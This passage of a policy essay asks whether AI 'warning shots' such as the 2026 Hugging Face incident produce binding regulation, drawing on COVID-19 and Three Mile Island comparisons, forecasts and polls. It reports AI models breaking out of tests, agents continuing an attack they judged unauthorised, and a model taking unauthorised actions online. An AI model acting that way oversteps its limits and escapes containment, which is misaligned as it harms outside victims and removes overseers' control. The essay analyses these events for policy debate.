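The third premise is weaker. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought there were now enough "data points" to show that more capable models could plausibly do serious harm. But *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, lists earlier events that should have shown this but prompted little response. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude Code tool to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in several attacks. Congress held a hearing on the attacks that also covered quantum and cloud computing. That winter, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. That breach did far more harm than the Hugging Face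 incident but got much less attention.

The essay suggests that the Hugging Face incident stood out partly because OpenAI stressed how serious it was. On 3 August, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee called the company in for a briefing, and 15 Republican state attorneys general demanded that it preserve its records. The comparison with the Mexico attack is imperfect because a human was behind that attack and its victims were abroad.

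Incidents may also become too common to shock anyone. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found three similar cases, and Meta had revealed another by 6 August. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to stop the development of superintelligence, predicted this problem in 2025. They wrote in *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, that after the first escape attempt, a slightly more serious one would not be news.

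A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose the first incident has a 5 percent chance of producing a binding rule. If every later incident has the same chance, the probability of at least one rule after ten incidents is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 percent.

| Effect of each incident on the next one's chance | Probability of a rule after ten incidents |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Raises it by a fifth | 76% |
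| Halves it | 10% |

In the last case, even a thousand incidents would not raise the probability above 10 percent. The 5 percent is invented, but whether officials become more alarmed or get used to incidents matters more than how many incidents there are. Officials showed no clear sign of having got used to them by the autumn, when the White House responded to Anthropic's disclosures and Australia to the Medicare breach, though that covers only a few months.

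### Warnings that nobody is ready for

Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks it is a mistake to wait for a warning shot. Elmore (2025) argues in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* that an event works as a warning only if it confirms something people already know would mean AI is dangerous, if they recognise this quickly, and if it points to a next step.

Elmore imagines an AI system that kills several thousand patients in intensive care. The first reports blame a power cut at one hospital and a faulty update at another. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has stopped paying attention, and some people don't believe the finding.

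In a comment quoted below Elmore's essay, the writer Gwern argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition nothing terrible happened, so anyone who was not already worried can see it as a minor bug that has been fixed. The economist Tyler Cowen took some comfort from the limited damage at Hugging Face. Astral Codex Ten compared his reasoning to judging a hurricane by the light rain at its edge, and argued that people already knew how harmful hacking can be and had been unsure only whether AI would do it unprompted. If so, this is the kind of near miss that should worry us most, because we know more about the hazard's consequences than about how often it arises.

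The earlier cases support Elmore's view that an event leads to regulatory change only if there are people ready to use it. They don't show that the wider public has to be ready, since regulators acted without any outside campaign after the shutdown failures at Salem and the British pension crisis.

Some researchers have tried to prepare officials instead. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* proposed five levels of severity for a loss of control over AI. On this scale, people can still reverse the problem at level 3, while at level 4 they may be losing that ability and the system may already have done real harm. The Hugging Face incident would be hard to place, since it did real harm but OpenAI could still stop the models.

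### What does COVID-19 suggest?

The best-known pessimistic argument comes from Soares (2022), in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*. It compares AI with gain-of-function research on viruses:

1. COVID-19 was an enormous warning about pandemics, whatever its origin.
2. Restricting gain-of-function research should have been easy, because few scientists do it and governments often pay for it.
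3. Governments still did not restrict it.
4. Restricting AI is much harder, because far more money is at stake and the danger is more abstract.
5. We should therefore not expect governments to respond well to a warning about AI.

Governments could also respond strongly but wrongly. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks but which some officials had already wanted to overthrow. They accept that politicians could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, but only if enough of them already wanted a ban. Companies might instead argue that the disaster showed the need for smarter AI.

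The main reply is that COVID-19 is only one case. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, told Soares that a government can fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one. Other readers suggested successes such as fixing the Y2K bug, tracking asteroids and the American programme to secure Soviet weapons. Less encouragingly, Kaj Sotala recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg's finding that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. Chemical weapons and the gases that damaged the ozone layer fit this description, but advanced AI does not.

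The third premise has also become less secure, because 2022 was probably too early to conclude that the pandemic had changed nothing. The US government had already restricted risky virus research for three years through a funding pause that began in 2014. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* describes President Trump preparing a crackdown on such research after COVID-19 had brought the debate into public view. The response took years, however, and Yudkowsky and Soares still saw little global coordination in 2025.

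Eli Lifland, another forecaster, replied to Soares with some quick estimates. He gave a 75 percent chance of at least one warning shot, a 50 percent chance that people working on AI safety would have a good plan for it, and a 35 percent chance that they would have enough influence to get the plan carried out. Together these give

0.75 × 0.50 × 0.35 ≈ 13 percent.

If we count the events of 2026 as the warning shot, the first number becomes 1, but the result rises only to about 18 percent. On these guesses, the shortage of plans and influence was always a bigger obstacle than the lack of a warning shot.

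Two AI safety researchers, Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, answered that they had mainly hoped warning shots would change AI companies, not governments. This has partly happened. OpenAI said in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had paused some training of its newest models and was still holding back its largest planned training run, though it can end its pause whenever it likes. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies also signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "pace" automated AI development.

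### Could governments act without an incident?

Some people who worry about AI think no warning shot is necessary. They argue that concern is growing anyway as models improve. In their view, politicians mostly lack attention and understanding rather than evidence, and would act if they realised AI threatened their own lives. Governments took nuclear weapons seriously before any rival had used one against them.

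There is good evidence that harm isn't necessary for binding rules. The US restrictions on Anthropic's models, the California and New York laws, and Australia's planned standards all came before the public knew about the summer's incidents.

But the alarm over Mythos suggests that a striking new ability can create some of the pressure for regulation that an accident would. ChatGPT's release also prompted a burst of policymaking, as Stefan Torges noted in a reply to Elmore, though little of it lasted. Gradually rising concern is less likely to produce a particular rule, because people worry about many different effects of AI.

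### Escaped models or badly run tests?

The Hugging Face incident shows how much the choice of rule depends on what people think happened. Within days, the law professor Klonick described three interpretations in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026). Some people were simply impressed by the models. Others, including ControlAI's Andrea Miotti, saw proof that AI was becoming too powerful to control, and Miotti again called for an international ban on superintelligence. Cybersecurity experts mostly blamed OpenAI. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called the incident "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

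Klonick agrees with the security experts and thinks OpenAI's account worked partly as an advertisement, because it made a failure of control sound like extraordinary ability. She wants audits of how companies contain their models, security standards for internal tests, liability for harm to outsiders and mandatory incident reports. She doubts that a power to switch off models would fix careless testing, and warns that a poor first law could be as hard to remove as the cookie notices on websites. Thallam (2026) similarly argues in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that years-old security standards would have prevented the recent failures at OpenAI and Anthropic, and suggests that Congress require incident reports.

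Others wanted stronger defences. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) warned that hospitals, utilities and banks could be at greater risk as capable models spread. The chipmaker Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share open AI tools for cyber defence. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* described the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort against limits on open models.

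| What the incident showed | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Models are becoming too powerful to control | A ban on superintelligence, or a power to shut models down |
| The company ran its tests carelessly | Security standards, audits, liability and incident reports |
| Defenders are falling behind | Better cyber defences, perhaps with open models |
| OpenAI's models are impressive | None |

The evidence supports the first two interpretations. OpenAI's own investigation found that the models had acted against the aims of their tasks. Some agents carried on after writing that the attack was probably unauthorised, while others refused to take part. But the company had also left out safeguards it used elsewhere. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.

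Ó hÉigeartaigh told Fortune (2026) that the models never abandoned the goal OpenAI had set them and only pursued it in an unexpected way. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that misalignment was always likely to look like this, with a system doing what someone asked in a way nobody wanted.

In July, Anthropic called three of its own incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. Its September assessment contradicted that explanation, finding flawed reasoning by the models as well as a misconfigured test, as Paganini (2026) reports in *A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*. A separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute is harder still to blame on a misconfiguration. The testers had deliberately given the model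 internet access, and it took unauthorised actions, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

The Three Mile Island accident also had several causes, and the NRC could require both better instruments and better training. The main American proposals on AI overlap too. According to Klonick, the AI Kill Switch bill would require large developers to report safety incidents and build ways to shut down their models, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. Another House bill, from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require incident reports, audits and published arguments that a model is safe. Incident reporting is probably the rule most likely to result from another incident, since it appears in both bills and in the proposals of Klonick, Thallam and OpenAI.

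To cover events like these, the rule would have to apply before a model's release. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) argues that safeguards must also address risky uses of models inside companies.

### How AI differs from nuclear power

The most important difference is that most countries have no established AI regulator with powers like the NRC's. In August 2026, the White House was instead working with companies on undisclosed safety measures, and lawmakers criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). Without a regulator, binding rules take longer to introduce after a first incident. A government that then creates one, as Australia plans to, could respond much faster to the next incident.

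AI companies also have more control over what the public learns. Reporters gathered near Three Mile Island within hours, but outsiders can't see most of what happens in an AI company's tests. According to Fortune, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions two days after the company disclosed the incident, and other AI executives demanded more details. OpenAI published a full report five weeks later. The essay *We have been warned* argues that OpenAI deserves little credit for the disclosure because the victim had already gone to the police.

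Some of OpenAI's staff noticed early signs of the behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not understand what those signs meant. This resembles the unheeded warning from Davis-Besse before Three Mile Island, except that only one company had the information this time. Secrecy makes rules less likely by hiding incidents, although a delay that later becomes public can add to the pressure for rules, as it did in Australia.

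AI changes so quickly that detailed rules are less likely to work. The NRC took five years to write its fire rule, and the plants it applied to were still there. AI companies replace their models within months. Yudkowsky and Soares add that when an AI system misbehaves, its developers can't trace the fault as NASA or air accident investigators can. OpenAI's report is a partial counterexample, since it identified habits that the models had picked up in training, but it is harder to write a rule about a habit than about a faulty valve. Duties to monitor, report and submit to audits would stay useful for longer than technical specifications. Fast progress also gives each incident more signal value, because the next model will probably be more capable.

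The AI industry's position has mixed effects on the chance of binding rules. American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by 1979, whereas AI companies are growing quickly and have much more to lose from strict limits. In late July, Altman was in Washington to press for the quick release of OpenAI's latest model. Yet in September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress to require common tests, independent assessments, incident reports and checks for misalignment before release. It also backed four California bills, two of which the governor signed that week (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Stanciuc warns that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. OpenAI's support raises the chance of rules that large companies can easily meet, but probably not of costly ones.

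International competition has the clearest effect. When the NRC required new instruments in control rooms, American utilities paid more, but no rival country gained a strategic advantage. In a comment quoted by Astral Codex Ten, the journalist Shakeel Hashim explains that leading AI developers fear stopping alone because others would carry on. The US government could solve this problem among American companies by regulating them all, but solving it between countries would require an agreement with China and a way to verify it. Competition is therefore a strong obstacle to limits on AI development, but a much weaker one to requirements to report incidents, which would hardly slow anyone down.

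### Polls and the midterm elections

American public opinion favours caution. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll in which 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8 percent said too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them. In one, a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

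These figures make it easier for politicians to support rules, but they don't show that the summer's incidents caused the concern. Telling a pollster that AI is moving too fast also requires no sacrifice. Opinion on AI could resemble opinion on nuclear power after Three Mile Island, with people supporting tighter rules but not wanting to give up what they already use.

In November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that this made strong AI legislation much more likely. The AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups favouring safety did well, which may make legislators less afraid of the industry. But the same analysis found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

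In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Candidates had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, so Congress could pass a major AI law that did little about models escaping from tests. Any bill would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto.
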